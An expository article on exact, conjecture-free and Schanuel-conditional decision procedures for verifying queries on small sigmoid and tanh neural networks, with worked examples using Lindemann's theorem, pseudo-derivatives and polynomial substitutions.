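# How far exact exponential-polynomial procedures reach on small sigmoid and tanh networks

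## Sigmoid networks, the questions asked of them, and what counts as an exact answer

A feed-forward neural network maps one list of real numbers to another through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to each sum. In a sigmoid network, that curve is the logistic sigmoid or the closely related hyperbolic tangent (tanh), both smooth S-shaped functions built from the exponential function eˣ. The goal of neural network verification is to prove statements about such a network for all inputs in a region, whereas testing covers only the individual inputs tried. A typical statement is that a controller's output never exceeds a certain limit while its sensor readings stay within range.

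For networks that use the piecewise linear activation ReLU, max(0, z), there are algorithms that always stop with the right answer, but nobody knows of one for sigmoid networks. The obstacle is the sigmoid's exponential, which raises an old question in mathematical logic. Some restricted questions about small sigmoid networks reduce to equations that mix polynomials with exponentials, and mathematicians can solve certain such equations exactly. How much these methods cover depends on the question and the network.

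### Networks and queries

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes on the theory of the field, defines a layer as a triple (A, b, f), where A is a matrix of rational numbers, b a vector of rational numbers and f an activation function. The layer maps an input vector x to f(Ax + b), and a network is a chain of layers, each feeding the next. The weights are rational because an algorithm has to read them in finite form. Trained networks meet this requirement automatically, since a floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. (An exact answer then concerns the mathematical function with those weights. A computer that rounds at every step evaluates a slightly different one.)

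The sigmoid is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It rises from 0 to 1 and reaches neither. The hyperbolic tangent is a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1:

tanh(z) = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) = 2σ(2z) − 1.

A tanh neuron is a sigmoid neuron with doubled weights, followed by a rescaling that the next layer can absorb. Both functions have inverses that can be written with natural logarithms: σ⁻¹(y) = ln y − ln(1 − y) for y between 0 and 1, and tanh⁻¹(y) = ½(ln(1 + y) − ln(1 − y)) for y between −1 and 1.

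A query is the question of whether some input in a given set makes the network's output meet a given condition. Safety properties usually have the form "for every input in the set, the output is acceptable". Such a property holds exactly when the answer is no to the query of whether some input in the set gives an unacceptable output.

It matters whether any constraint in a query contains both inputs and outputs. For a single neuron y = σ(2x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, the question of whether y can reach 9/10 puts separate linear constraints on the inputs and the output. Applying σ⁻¹ turns y ≥ 9/10 into 2x₁ − x₂ ≥ ln 9 ≈ 2.197. The left side is at most 2, so the answer is no. Bollig calls queries with separate linear constraints on inputs and outputs "reachability formulas". The constraints are also separate when the condition on the outputs is polynomial, and in many robustness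 questions, such as whether the wrong class can score at least as high as the right one while the pixels stay within a small box.

Now ask of the same neuron whether y can equal x₁. This is a joint condition, and the inverse sigmoid no longer separates the pieces. Writing the neuron as y(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ with z = 2x₁ − x₂, and putting x₁ for y, gives

x₁ · (1 + e^(2x₁ − x₂)) = e^(2x₁ − x₂),

with x₁ both inside and outside the exponential. Here the answer happens to be easy. Along x₂ = 0 the output starts above x₁ (0.5 against 0) and ends below it (about 0.88 against 1), so the two must meet somewhere. In general nothing so convenient turns up. One of Bollig's sample specifications, that a network compute the maximum of its inputs, leads to a joint condition as well, because a violation is an output that differs from the largest input.

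A procedure answers a class of queries exactly if it stops on every query in the class with a correct yes or no, including borderline cases where the output touches a threshold without crossing it. The answer is unconditional if the proof that the procedure always stops with a correct answer uses no unproved conjecture. Methods that may err within a chosen tolerance avoid much of the difficulty but answer a weaker question.

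### From Tarski's theorem to the exponential

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single algorithm answers all of them and always stops. Statements about whole numbers with addition and multiplication are not decidable, a result that goes back to Gödel. Real arithmetic consists of the statements built from +, ·, < and integers, with "and", "or", "not", "there exists" and "for every", where the variables range over the reals. Alfred Tarski proved that real arithmetic, by contrast, is decidable. He used quantifier elimination, which replaces a statement containing "there exists" with an equivalent one that lacks it. For example, "there exists an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. Repeating the step until no quantifier remains leaves comparisons between integers, which can be checked directly. Tarski's algorithm was too slow to be practical. Later ones run in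 doubly exponential time, as Bollig notes.

ReLU networks can be described in real arithmetic without multiplying two variables, because y = max(0, z) means "either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z". A sigmoid neuron is described by y(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ, and real arithmetic has no eᶻ. Adding the function eˣ gives the real exponential field. Its equations set exponential polynomials equal to zero. These are polynomials in variables and their exponentials, such as x·eˣ − 3. A second hidden layer puts exponentials inside exponentials, as in e^σ(x). Giving each intermediate value its own variable removes the nesting but adds variables.

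Tarski asked whether the theory of the real numbers remains decidable when the exponential function is added. This question, called Tarski's exponential function problem, is still open, and Bollig's notes show that verification for networks mixing sigmoid, tanh and two ReLU-type activations is equivalent to it. *On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) reviews the main known results, which are mostly encouraging. Quantifier elimination fails, by an old counterexample of Osgood's, but in 1996 Alex Wilkie proved a weaker property, model completeness: every formula is equivalent to one that has only "there exists" quantifiers, all at the front. It follows that any set of real numbers definable in this language is a finite union of intervals and points, a property called o-minimality. The whole numbers are not such a set, so the theory can't be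 proved undecidable in the standard way, which is to define the whole numbers inside it and apply Gödel's result. Nobody has found another way to prove it undecidable, and a proof that it is decidable is held up by an unsolved problem about individual numbers.

### Why more digits are not enough

Suppose a query reduces to whether a one-neuron network's output at x = 1, which is σ(1), exceeds 2721/3722. Both numbers round to 0.7310586 at seven decimal places, but at nine the output is 0.731058579 and the fraction is 0.731058571. This calculation proves that the output is larger, because error bounds for the exponential are well understood. Finitely many digits are enough to distinguish any two different numbers this way.

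Suppose the query comes down to whether σ(1) + σ(−1) exceeds 1. The difference is exactly zero, since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) for every z, but no number of digits can prove it. A program that only computes more digits will run forever on this input, because it can never rule out a nonzero difference too small to have shown up yet. *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*, a survey by Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues of algorithms that meet this difficulty, explains that approximation may never finish when a number can be positive, negative or zero, but always finishes when zero is ruled out in advance. An exact procedure therefore needs a zero test, a way to decide whether a number given by a formula is exactly zero.

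The Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem of 1885 supplies one for some formulas. A number is algebraic if it is a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients, as √2 is, and transcendental otherwise. Numbers are linearly independent over the rationals if no combination of them with rational coefficients, not all zero, equals zero. They are algebraically independent if they satisfy no nonzero polynomial equation with rational coefficients. The theorem states that if α₁, …, αₖ are algebraic and linearly independent over the rationals, then e^α₁, …, e^αₖ are algebraically independent.

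The theorem shows that e² is transcendental when applied to the number 2, and that no polynomial relation connects e and e^√2 when applied to 1 and √2. It does not apply to the pair 1 and 2, because 2 is a rational multiple of 1, and the corresponding exponentials do satisfy a polynomial relation, since e² is the square of e.

This is enough to test any one-hidden-layer sigmoid network, with a linear output layer, at a rational input. All the sums inside the hidden neurons are then rational numbers. If κ is a common denominator, every exponential in the formula is a whole-number power of t = e^(1/κ), and clearing fractions turns "is this combination of outputs zero?" into "is P(t) = 0?" for some polynomial P with rational coefficients. Since t is transcendental, that happens only when every coefficient of P is zero, which is a matter of bookkeeping. In the example, t = e and

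σ(1) + σ(−1) − 1 = t/(1 + t) + 1/(1 + t) − 1,

which simplifies to zero whatever t is.

The argument fails when an exponent is not algebraic, because the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem then no longer applies directly. A second hidden layer can produce such an exponent. For example, σ(1) is transcendental, so the theorem does not cover e^σ(1). Joint conditions can cause the same problem in shallow networks. The solution of x·eˣ = 3 is transcendental, because if x were algebraic, eˣ = 3/x would be algebraic too, which contradicts the theorem.

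### Schanuel's conjecture and the conditional zero test

In the 1960s Stephen Schanuel made a conjecture that would cover these cases: if the complex numbers β₁, …, βₖ are linearly independent over the rationals, then some k of the 2k numbers β₁, …, βₖ, e^β₁, …, e^βₖ are algebraically independent. When the β's are algebraic, none of them can belong to an algebraically independent set, so the k independent numbers must be the exponentials. This special case is the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem.

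The numbers β₁ = 1 and β₂ = e are linearly independent over the rationals because e is irrational. The conjecture therefore implies that at least two of the numbers 1, e, e and eᵉ are algebraically independent, and these can only be e and eᵉ. Nobody has proved that they are. The conjecture would also imply that e and π are algebraically independent, which mathematicians expect but have not proved.

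Karimov and colleagues explain how computer algebra turns the conjecture into an algorithm, following work by Daniel Richardson. The procedure runs two searches side by side. One computes more and more digits, hoping to show that the number is not zero. The other looks for whole-number relations among the exponents, and each relation it can certify lets it rewrite one exponential in terms of the others. Consider

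e^σ(1) · e^σ(−1) − e,

the kind of expression a second layer produces. The digits give 0.000… without end. Meanwhile the second search tries small whole-number combinations of the exponents σ(1), σ(−1) and 1, finds that σ(1) + σ(−1) − 1 = 0, and certifies this symbolically, as above. It can then replace e^σ(−1) with e/e^σ(1), and the expression collapses to e − e. Every such step removes an exponential, so there can be only finitely many. Once no relation among the exponents is left, Schanuel's conjecture rules out any accidental relation among the quantities that remain. Either the formula is identically zero, which is visible by algebra, or the number is not zero and the digits will eventually show it.

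Schanuel's conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the procedure stops. Each answer comes with a certificate that is valid whether or not the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is false, the program might run forever on some input, but it would never return a false answer. In verification, a user who gets a "safe" result can therefore rely on it without waiting for a proof of the conjecture, but has no guarantee beforehand that the procedure will return an answer.

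### Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem

In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that if Schanuel's conjecture holds for real numbers, the real exponential field is decidable. Every query on a sigmoid or tanh network with rational weights would then be decidable too, at any depth, with separate or joint conditions.

Their proof centers on an algorithm that tests whether an exponential polynomial p(x₁, …, xₙ, e^x₁, …, e^xₙ) has a real zero. Checking for sign changes can miss zeros. For example, eˣ − x − 1 is zero at x = 0 and positive everywhere else, so evaluating it near 0 gives small positive numbers that don't show whether a zero exists. Wilkie had shown that if p has a zero, then it has one that is also a nonsingular root of some helper system of n exponential polynomial equations in n unknowns. Nonsingular means that the determinant of the system's partial derivatives is not zero at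 the root. Newton's method converges at such a root, and standard tests can confirm that the root exists. In the example, the helper equation is eˣ − 1 = 0, whose root at 0 is nonsingular because the derivative there is 1. The algorithm runs through all helper systems and all approximate roots, and for each confirmed root it tests whether p is exactly zero there. The proof uses Schanuel's conjecture for this zero test.

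This search confirms that a zero exists whenever one does, but it cannot by itself show that there is none. To cover that case, Macintyre and Wilkie add a list of axioms that a machine can generate. They show that these axioms, together with all true statements of the form "this exponential polynomial has a zero", are enough to prove or disprove every statement in the language. The full procedure lists the logical consequences of the axioms and these true statements until either the statement in question or its negation appears.

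Macintyre and Wilkie also worked out how much of Schanuel's conjecture the result needs. For any helper system and polynomial expression p, a theorem of Khovanskii's implies that the system has only finitely many nonsingular roots, so among the nonzero values of p at those roots, one is closest to zero. There is therefore a whole number η such that any value of p at those roots with size at most 1/η must be exactly zero. Once η is known, approximation is enough to decide whether a value is zero, because η determines how many digits to compute. It is not known whether an algorithm can calculate η from the formulas. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the real exponential field is decidable if and only if such an algorithm exists, and the claim that one exists is now called the weak Schanuel conjecture. A counterexample to the full conjecture would therefore not by itself answer Tarski's question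 in the negative.

In a paper of March 2026, revised in June, Berarducci and Gallinaro assume Schanuel's conjecture for the reals and show that a short, natural list of axioms implies every true statement about the real exponential field. The axioms are those for an ordered field, the rule that every nonempty bounded set definable in the language has a least upper bound, and the requirements that exp is its own derivative and equals 1 at 0. Decidability follows again, since a machine can list all proofs from these axioms until it finds one that proves or refutes the given statement.

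Berarducci and Gallinaro's unconditional theorem is narrower. It establishes model completeness for a similar list of axioms, but for the exponential restricted to the interval from −1 to 1 and set to zero elsewhere. This cut-off function is often enough for networks, because bounded inputs keep the sums inside the neurons bounded, and eᶻ = (e^(z/N))ᴺ brings any bounded exponent into the interval. But model completeness only reduces every formula to one with "there exists" quantifiers at the front, without providing a way to tell which of those are true. To show that their axioms settle every statement about the cut-off exponential, Berarducci and Gallinaro need Schanuel's conjecture again, so this route gives no unconditional guarantee even when the inputs are bounded.

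### Where the conjecture stands

According to Karimov and colleagues, number theorists in the 1970s broadly agreed that Schanuel's conjecture was very likely true and would be extremely hard to prove, and little has changed since. Whether this is still so in 2026 needs checking, because djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post of 2 December, that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis.

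Schanuel's conjecture and Tarski's problem both appear to be open still, as of early December 2026. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and Their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (Kojelis and Lutz, October 2026), a paper on neural networks that process graphs, calls the conjecture a famous unsolved problem and proves its main theorem only on the assumption that it holds. *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, November 2026) also assumes it, for a theorem about common zeros of exponential polynomials, and these are specialists who would have every reason to drop the assumption if they could. On Tarski's problem, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026), which applies o-minimality to physics, still lists decidability with the real exponential as a conjecture. A proof of Schanuel's conjecture would make every query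 on sigmoid and tanh networks decidable, but only by enumerating proofs, with no bound on the running time.

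## Procedures with one variable inside the exponential, and the single neuron

Some queries on sigmoid networks can be answered without assuming Schanuel's conjecture. If only one variable appears inside an exponential, Lindemann's theorem, the single-exponent case of the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, is enough. It states that e^α is transcendental for every nonzero algebraic α. An exact procedure based on this theorem answers every query on a single neuron with any number of inputs, and also covers a narrow class of larger layers.

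### The sentences the procedure accepts

Achatz, McCallum and Weispfenning (2008), in *Deciding polynomial-exponential problems*, extend real arithmetic in one respect. Their sentences have all quantifiers at the front and compare polynomials with integer coefficients. Only the outermost variable, the one whose quantifier comes first, may occur in the exponential function. Such a sentence has the form

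∃x Q₁u₁ … Qₙuₙ: φ(x, eˣ, u₁, …, uₙ),

where each Q is "there exists" or "for every", and φ joins polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". The first quantifier may also be "for every", because the procedure can decide the negated sentence instead. The variable x may occur outside the exponential as well as inside it.

The sentence "there is an x such that u² + xu + eˣ > 0 for every u" belongs to the class. The sentence "there are x and u with u·eˣ + x·eᵘ = 1" does not, because it has two variables in exponents and only one of them can come first. Nested exponentials such as e^(eˣ) are also excluded.

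Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti, in *On the Existential Theory of the Reals Enriched with Integer Powers*, cite this class as a nontrivial part of the real exponential field that is decidable without any conjecture. They write its sentences as ∃x∃y: y = eˣ ∧ φ(x, y), where φ is any formula of real arithmetic. The formula φ can have any number of further variables, with quantifiers in any order, but the exponential enters only through a single point (x, eˣ) on its graph.

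### From many variables to one

The first step treats eˣ as a variable y, unrelated to x, and eliminates u₁, …, uₙ by quantifier elimination for real arithmetic. In the example, "u² + xu + y > 0 for every u" is equivalent to x² − 4y < 0. This equivalence holds for all real x and y, so it holds when y = eˣ. Substituting eˣ for y leaves a question about one variable, namely whether some x satisfies x² − 4eˣ < 0. In general, the result is a combination of sign conditions on finitely many functions p(x, eˣ), where each p is a polynomial with integer coefficients.

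The second step isolates the real roots of these functions, which means finding small intervals with rational endpoints, each containing exactly one root. The function x² − 4eˣ has one root, near −1.134.

The roots cut the line into open pieces on which none of the functions changes sign, so the third step tests each root and one rational point in each piece. At x = 0, to the right of the root, x² − 4eˣ is −4, so the sentence is true. Achatz and colleagues implemented the whole procedure in Redlog, a computer logic system.

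### Isolating the roots

The second step relies mostly on calculus. A function only rises or only falls between two neighbouring roots of its derivative, so it has at most one root there, and its signs at the two ends determine whether it has one. But the derivative is again a polynomial in x and eˣ, whose roots are just as hard to find. McCallum and Weispfenning (2012), in *Deciding polynomial-transcendental problems*, solve this by differentiating and then dividing out any power of eˣ that all terms share. They call the result the pseudo-derivative. The division changes neither the roots nor the signs, since eˣ is always positive, and repeating the operation leads to a constant after finitely many steps.

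An example from *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* (2019) starts with

f(x) = (6x − 1)e²ˣ − (8x + 1)eˣ − 1.

The table lists the function's successive pseudo-derivatives below it. The procedure calculates the roots from the bottom row up, because the roots in each row are the turning points of the function one row above.

| Function | Shape | Roots (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
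| (6x − 1)e²ˣ − (8x + 1)eˣ − 1 | rises, falls, rises | −3.15, −0.70, 0.755 |
| (12x + 4)eˣ − (8x + 9) | falls, then rises | −1.515, 0.358 |
| (12x + 16)eˣ − 8 | falls, then rises | −0.369 |
| 12x + 28 | rises | −7/3 |
| 12 | constant | none |

In the top row, f is close to −1 on the far left. It climbs to about 0.96 at −1.515, drops to about −4.18 at 0.358 and then grows without limit, so it crosses zero three times. Bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval and keeps the half where the sign changes, locates each crossing as closely as needed.

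The difficult step is determining the sign of f at a turning point. A turning point such as −1.515… is usually transcendental, and if f were exactly zero there, computing more digits could never confirm it.

### Why Lindemann's theorem makes it stop

A function that vanishes at a turning point has a double root there. Lindemann's theorem rules out double roots everywhere except at x = 0.

Let p(x, y) be a polynomial with integer coefficients. Removing repeated factors changes no roots of p(x, eˣ), and neither does removing a factor y, since eˣ is never zero. So assume that p is square-free, meaning that no factor occurs twice, and that y does not divide it. By the chain rule the derivative of p(x, eˣ) is q(x, eˣ), where

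q = ∂p/∂x + y · ∂p/∂y.

These two polynomials have no common factor. Suppose an irreducible polynomial g divided both. By the product rule, g would then divide its own derivative polynomial, ∂g/∂x + y · ∂g/∂y. That polynomial has no higher degree than g in either variable, so it would be a constant c times g. The function g(x, eˣ) would then satisfy f′ = c·f, whose solutions are the multiples of e^(cx). So g would be a multiple of y, which the assumption excludes.

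If α is a double root of p(x, eˣ), both p and q vanish at the point (α, e^α). Two polynomials in two variables without a common factor vanish together at only finitely many points, and when their coefficients are integers, these points have algebraic coordinates. So α and e^α are both algebraic, and by Lindemann's theorem α = 0.

The point x = 0 causes no trouble, because e⁰ = 1 and the function and all its derivatives have integer values there. The function eˣ − x − 1, which touches zero at x = 0, is an example of the one permitted exception. Elsewhere, a function can come very close to touching zero but never touch it. For example, x·eˣ + k has its lowest value, k − 1/e, at x = −1. It would touch zero only if k were 1/e = 0.367879…, which is impossible because k is rational and 1/e is not. With k = 0.3678 there are two roots and with k = 0.3679 there are none, and computing 1/e to finitely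 many digits is enough to tell the two cases apart.

The same reasoning applies to the sign of one function at a root of another. Once the procedure has split all the polynomials into irreducible factors, two different factors can both be zero only at x = 0. At any other root of one factor, the other factors are nonzero, so approximating their values closely enough always determines their signs.

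### Counting roots without bisection

The argument shows that the procedure terminates but not how long it takes, and Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti note that the procedure has no known complexity bound. Barbagallo, Jeronimo and Sabia (2015), in *Zero counting for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions*, use a different method that gives a complexity bound for functions p(x, e^h(x)), where h may be any polynomial with integer coefficients.

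They treat p and its derivative as polynomials in y and apply Euclid's algorithm to them. Up to signs, the remainders form a Sturm sequence, so the drop in the number of sign changes along the sequence from one end of an interval to the other equals the number of roots in between. The construction breaks down where certain polynomials in x alone are zero, so the algorithm cuts the line at those points. The method's advantage is that these points are algebraic, so it never has to determine a sign at a transcendental point. At an algebraic α, the value G(α, e^h(α)) is zero only if G(α, y) vanishes for every y, or if h(α) = 0 and G(α, 1) = 0, and both conditions involve only polynomials.

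For the nonzero values, Barbagallo and colleagues use an explicit lower bound on the distance between e^β and α when α and β are both algebraic. If α and β are roots of quadratic equations with coefficients no larger than 10, the bound has several quadrillion zeros after the decimal point, and their algorithm as stated always computes to that precision. A practical program would instead double its precision until it can determine the sign, which usually takes only a few digits. They use the bound to prove a limit on the running time.

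The 2019 sequel, by the same three mathematicians, turns root counting into a decision procedure. Given a function f and a second function g, its algorithm computes the number of roots of f where g is positive minus the number where g is negative. Running it with g, g² and the constant 1 gives three linear equations, which can be solved for the number of roots where g is positive, the number where it is negative and the number where it is zero. The paper's complexity bound also holds in several variables if all quantifiers are "there exists", as they are in every query on a network.

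### Neighbouring classes

The termination argument uses little that is special to eˣ. McCallum and Weispfenning extended the procedure in 2012 to the natural logarithm and the inverse tangent. According to Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti, the function must in general be analytic and "strongly transcendental", which roughly means that its argument and value are never both algebraic, apart from exceptional points such as x = 0 for eˣ or x = 1 for ln x. The 2012 paper also shows how to rewrite sentences containing hyperbolic functions, the family that includes tanh, so that the method applies. It allows trigonometric functions only on a bounded interval. One reason for caution is Daniel Richardson's 1969 proof, recalled in Chen and Xia's *Reduction of Transcendental Decision Problems over the Reals* (2024), that a theory combining polynomials, exponentials and an unrestricted sine, with the constants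 π and log 2, is undecidable.

An older class, from Weispfenning's *Deciding Linear-Transcendental Problems* (2000), lets the ordinary variables be integers as well as reals, but requires them to occur linearly instead of in polynomials. The zero test again uses Lindemann's theorem. Integer variables suit inputs such as 8-bit pixel values. For "there exists" sentences, the procedure also returns sample solutions, which in verification are concrete counterexamples.

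In 2015, *Quantifier elimination for a class of exponential polynomial formulas* presented a procedure that takes a formula with free variables and returns an equivalent formula without quantifiers, rather than only a yes-or-no answer. A user could leave a threshold or a weight open and learn for which values a property holds.

### A threshold on one neuron

Many questions about a single neuron need none of this machinery. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so for a threshold c between 0 and 1,

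σ(w·x + b) ≥ c exactly when w·x + b ≥ ln(c/(1 − c)).

The left side is a linear function of the inputs. Over a box, it is largest when each input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and each input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Over any other region defined by linear inequalities, linear programming finds the maximum exactly. If the data are rational, the maximum is a rational number m, and the query reduces to comparing m with a logarithm.

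Lindemann's theorem guarantees that this comparison ends. If m = ln(c/(1 − c)) with m and c rational, then e^m = c/(1 − c) is rational, so by the theorem m = 0 and hence c = 1/2. For every other rational threshold c, m and ln(c/(1 − c)) differ.

The neuron σ(2x₁ − x₂ + 1/2), with both inputs between 0 and 1, never outputs more than 0.95. Its argument is largest at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where it is 2.5, and an output of 0.95 would require an argument of ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.944. The largest output is σ(2.5) ≈ 0.9241418, so the property still holds with 0.92415 in place of 0.95 but fails with 0.92414. The comparison of 2.5 with the threshold's logarithm terminates for every decimal threshold, however close to the maximum output. If the bias is changed to −2 and the threshold to 1/2, the largest output occurs at the same corner and equals the threshold. Rational arithmetic alone confirms this,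 because the largest argument and ln 1 are both 0.

For tanh and a threshold between −1 and 1,

tanh(w·x + b) ≥ c exactly when w·x + b ≥ ½ ln((1 + c)/(1 − c)),

and for rational data equality can occur only at c = 0. The tanh neuron with the same weights and the original bias of 1/2 violates the bound of 0.95. The limit on the argument is now ½ ln 39 ≈ 1.832, which 2.5 exceeds, and the output at the corner is about 0.987.

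Adding polynomial conditions on the inputs or on the output changes little, as long as no condition involves both. A polynomial condition on the output alone confines it to finitely many points and intervals with algebraic endpoints, and each endpoint between 0 and 1 acts as a threshold. The extreme values of w·x + b over a region defined by polynomial conditions are also algebraic, if they are finite. Lindemann's theorem still applies because it covers algebraic numbers, not just rational ones.

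### Joint conditions on one neuron

Inversion fails once a constraint contains both the inputs and the output. At first sight the procedure of Achatz and colleagues fails too, because e^(w·x + b) has all the inputs in its exponent. The remedy is to give the argument of the neuron its own variable z and to quantify over it first:

∃z ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ ∃y: z = w·x + b ∧ y(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ ∧ C(x, y),

where C stands for any polynomial conditions on the inputs and the output y. Quantifiers that all say "there exists" may change places freely, so this sentence expresses the original query, and its only exponential is eᶻ. For a tanh neuron the middle equation becomes y(e²ᶻ + 1) = e²ᶻ − 1. *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* uses this device for any polynomial h(x₁, …, xₙ) in the exponent, so a neuron whose argument is a polynomial in the inputs fits as well.

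The variable z includes the bias because leaving it out could put the sentence outside the class. With z = w·x and a bias of 1/2, the exponential would be e^(z + 1/2) = √e · eᶻ, and the class does not allow the transcendental coefficient √e.

Consider again the sigmoid neuron σ(2x₁ − x₂ + 1/2) on the unit square, and the query whether its output can equal x₁. Write t for eᶻ. Then x₁ = y = t/(1 + t), which always lies between 0 and 1, and x₂ = 2x₁ + 1/2 − z. The requirement that x₂ lie between 0 and 1 turns, after multiplication by 2(1 + t), into

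(5 − 2z)t + 1 − 2z ≥ 0 and (3 − 2z)t − 1 − 2z ≤ 0.

This elimination step, done by hand, leaves two functions of z and eᶻ. The first is positive to the left of its only root, near 2.321, and the second is negative to the right of its only root, near 0.937. Both conditions hold between the roots, so the answer is yes. The test point z = 2 gives the input x₁ ≈ 0.881, x₂ ≈ 0.262.

Suppose the query also requires x₁ ≤ 7/10. This adds the condition 3t − 7 ≤ 0, or z ≤ ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847. The other two conditions require z to be at least about 0.937, so the answer is now no, and the procedure has proved this for every point of the square.

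Not every question about a single neuron is a query in this sense. Asking whether two inputs less than 0.1 apart can give outputs that differ by more than 0.02 means evaluating the neuron twice. The formula then contains two exponentials, e^z and e^z′, whose exponents vary independently, and it falls outside the class. (This particular question can often be settled by calculus, since the slope of the sigmoid never exceeds 1/4.)

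### Layers driven by one linear combination

The class also includes layers with several neurons if all their arguments are rational multiples of the same z = w·x + b. If κ is a common denominator of these multiples and u = z/κ is the outermost variable, every exponential in the layer is an integer power of s = eᵘ.

For example, a layer may have three neurons with the arguments

2x₁ − x₂ + 1/2, 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 and −x₁ + x₂/2 − 1/4.

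They are z, 2z and −z/2, so κ = 2 and u = z/2. The outputs are

σ(z) = s²/(1 + s²), σ(2z) = s⁴/(1 + s⁴) and σ(−z/2) = 1/(1 + s).

Any weighted sum of them is a fraction of two polynomials in s. The denominators are always positive, so multiplying them out leaves polynomial conditions on u, s and the inputs. Joint conditions are allowed, as before.

The drawback is that the degree can become large. Two neurons with the arguments z and 1.001z need κ = 1000 and produce the powers s¹⁰⁰⁰ and s¹⁰⁰¹. The multiples also have to be rational. *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems* (Chen and Ge, 2022) studies differential equations whose solutions can mix exponentials at arbitrary algebraic rates, such as eᵗ and e^(√2·t), and its procedures are complete only under Schanuel's conjecture. Such pairs do not occur in the layers considered here because the weights are rational.

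A sigmoid neuron with nonzero weights outputs 1/2 where its argument is zero. This set is a point for one input variable, a line for two and a hyperplane in general. A layer qualifies when its neurons' arguments are rational multiples of one another, which happens exactly when all the neurons share this set. In a network with one input, every neuron's curve must therefore pass through height 1/2 at the same x. Layers without biases always meet this condition because all their curves pass through 1/2 at x = 0. Training does not push layers with biases toward meeting it.

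The procedure cannot handle a two-input layer with neurons σ(x₁) and σ(x₂), because the layer needs two variables inside exponentials. It can also fail on a layer with one input. The neurons σ(x) and σ(x + 1) have the exponentials eˣ and e^(x+1) = e·eˣ, so the polynomials that describe the layer have coefficients containing e, but the procedure accepts only integer coefficients.

The proof of termination breaks down when the coefficients involve e, so the problem goes beyond the input format. At a double root α, the numbers α and e^α then satisfy polynomial equations whose coefficients involve e, which Lindemann's theorem does not rule out. For example, the function eˣ − e·x has a double root at x = 1, where α = 1 and e^α = e, and is positive everywhere else.

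## Networks with one input and one hidden layer

For a large class of queries, coefficients that contain e turn out to be harmless. Consider a network with one input and N neurons in a single hidden layer,

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢσ(wᵢx + bᵢ),

where the sum runs over the neurons and all parameters are rational. If the query puts separate conditions on x and on the output, an exact procedure can answer it without any conjecture, whatever the biases bᵢ are. Joint conditions such as f(x) ≥ x are harder. For those, the guarantee depends on how the biases relate to the weights.

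### From a network to a polynomial

Suppose for now that all the biases are zero. Let D be a common denominator of the weights and let t = e^(x/D). Every exponential is then an integer power of t, so the network is a ratio of two polynomials in t, with a positive denominator. The same substitution works for any layer whose units all depend on the same linear combination of the inputs.

Every positive t corresponds to exactly one input, x = D·ln t, so multiplying out the denominator turns "f(x) ≥ θ" into a polynomial inequality in t alone, and the query into a statement of real arithmetic. The same method works for networks with several outputs and polynomial conditions on them, because all the outputs are rational functions of the same t. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) uses this substitution in a theorem about networks with one hidden layer.

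Take f(x) = σ(2x) − σ(x). Here D = 1 and t = eˣ, so

f(x) = t²/(1 + t²) − t/(1 + t) = t(t − 1)/((1 + t)(1 + t²)).

The output is at least 1/10 somewhere exactly if

t³ − 9t² + 11t + 1 ≤ 0 for some t > 0.

At t = 3 the left side is −20, so the answer is yes. The inequality holds for t between about 1.566 and 7.519, or x between about 0.448 and 2.017. A computer cannot store x = ln 3, the input corresponding to t = 3, exactly, but nearby rational inputs also satisfy the inequality. For example, at x = 1.1 the output is about 0.14999.

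The corresponding inequality for the threshold 1/5 is t³ − 4t² + 6t + 1 ≤ 0. The left side equals t((t − 2)² + 2) + 1, which is positive for every t > 0, so the output never reaches 1/5.

The largest output lies between these thresholds and can be found exactly by algebra. Setting the derivative of the fraction to zero gives t⁴ − 2t³ − 2t² − 2t + 1 = 0. The root above 1 is t ≈ 2.890, where f equals √((5√5 − 11)/8) ≈ 0.15014. This maximum is algebraic, so real arithmetic can also handle it as a threshold, and the exact answer is that f reaches it. However, f does so only at x = ln(2.890…) ≈ 1.061, which is transcendental, so no floating-point input attains the maximum.

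### Biases and interval endpoints

A bias multiplies the exponential by a constant, since e^(wx + b) = e^b · e^(wx). Restricting x to the interval from α to β also introduces constants, because t then ranges from e^(α/D) to e^(β/D). The language of real arithmetic has no symbols for these constants, but they are all integer powers of s = e^(1/B), where B is a common denominator of the biases and of α/D and β/D.

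For example, let f(x) = σ(x + 1) − σ(x). With t = eˣ and s = e,

f(x) = (s − 1)t/((1 + st)(1 + t)).

Is the output ever at least 1/4? Multiplying out gives

st² + (5 − 3s)t + 1 ≤ 0 for some t > 0.

Now treat s as an unknown number greater than 1. The discriminant of the quadratic is (9s − 25)(s − 1), and a suitable t exists exactly if s ≥ 25/9. So the question about the network has become the question whether e is at least 25/9 = 2.777…, and the answer is no. For a general threshold θ between 0 and 1, the condition is

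e ≥ ((1 + θ)/(1 − θ))².

For θ = 6/25 the right side is 961/361 ≈ 2.662, which is less than e, so the network reaches 0.24. The two sides are never equal for a rational θ, because e is irrational, so computing e to enough digits always shows which side is larger.

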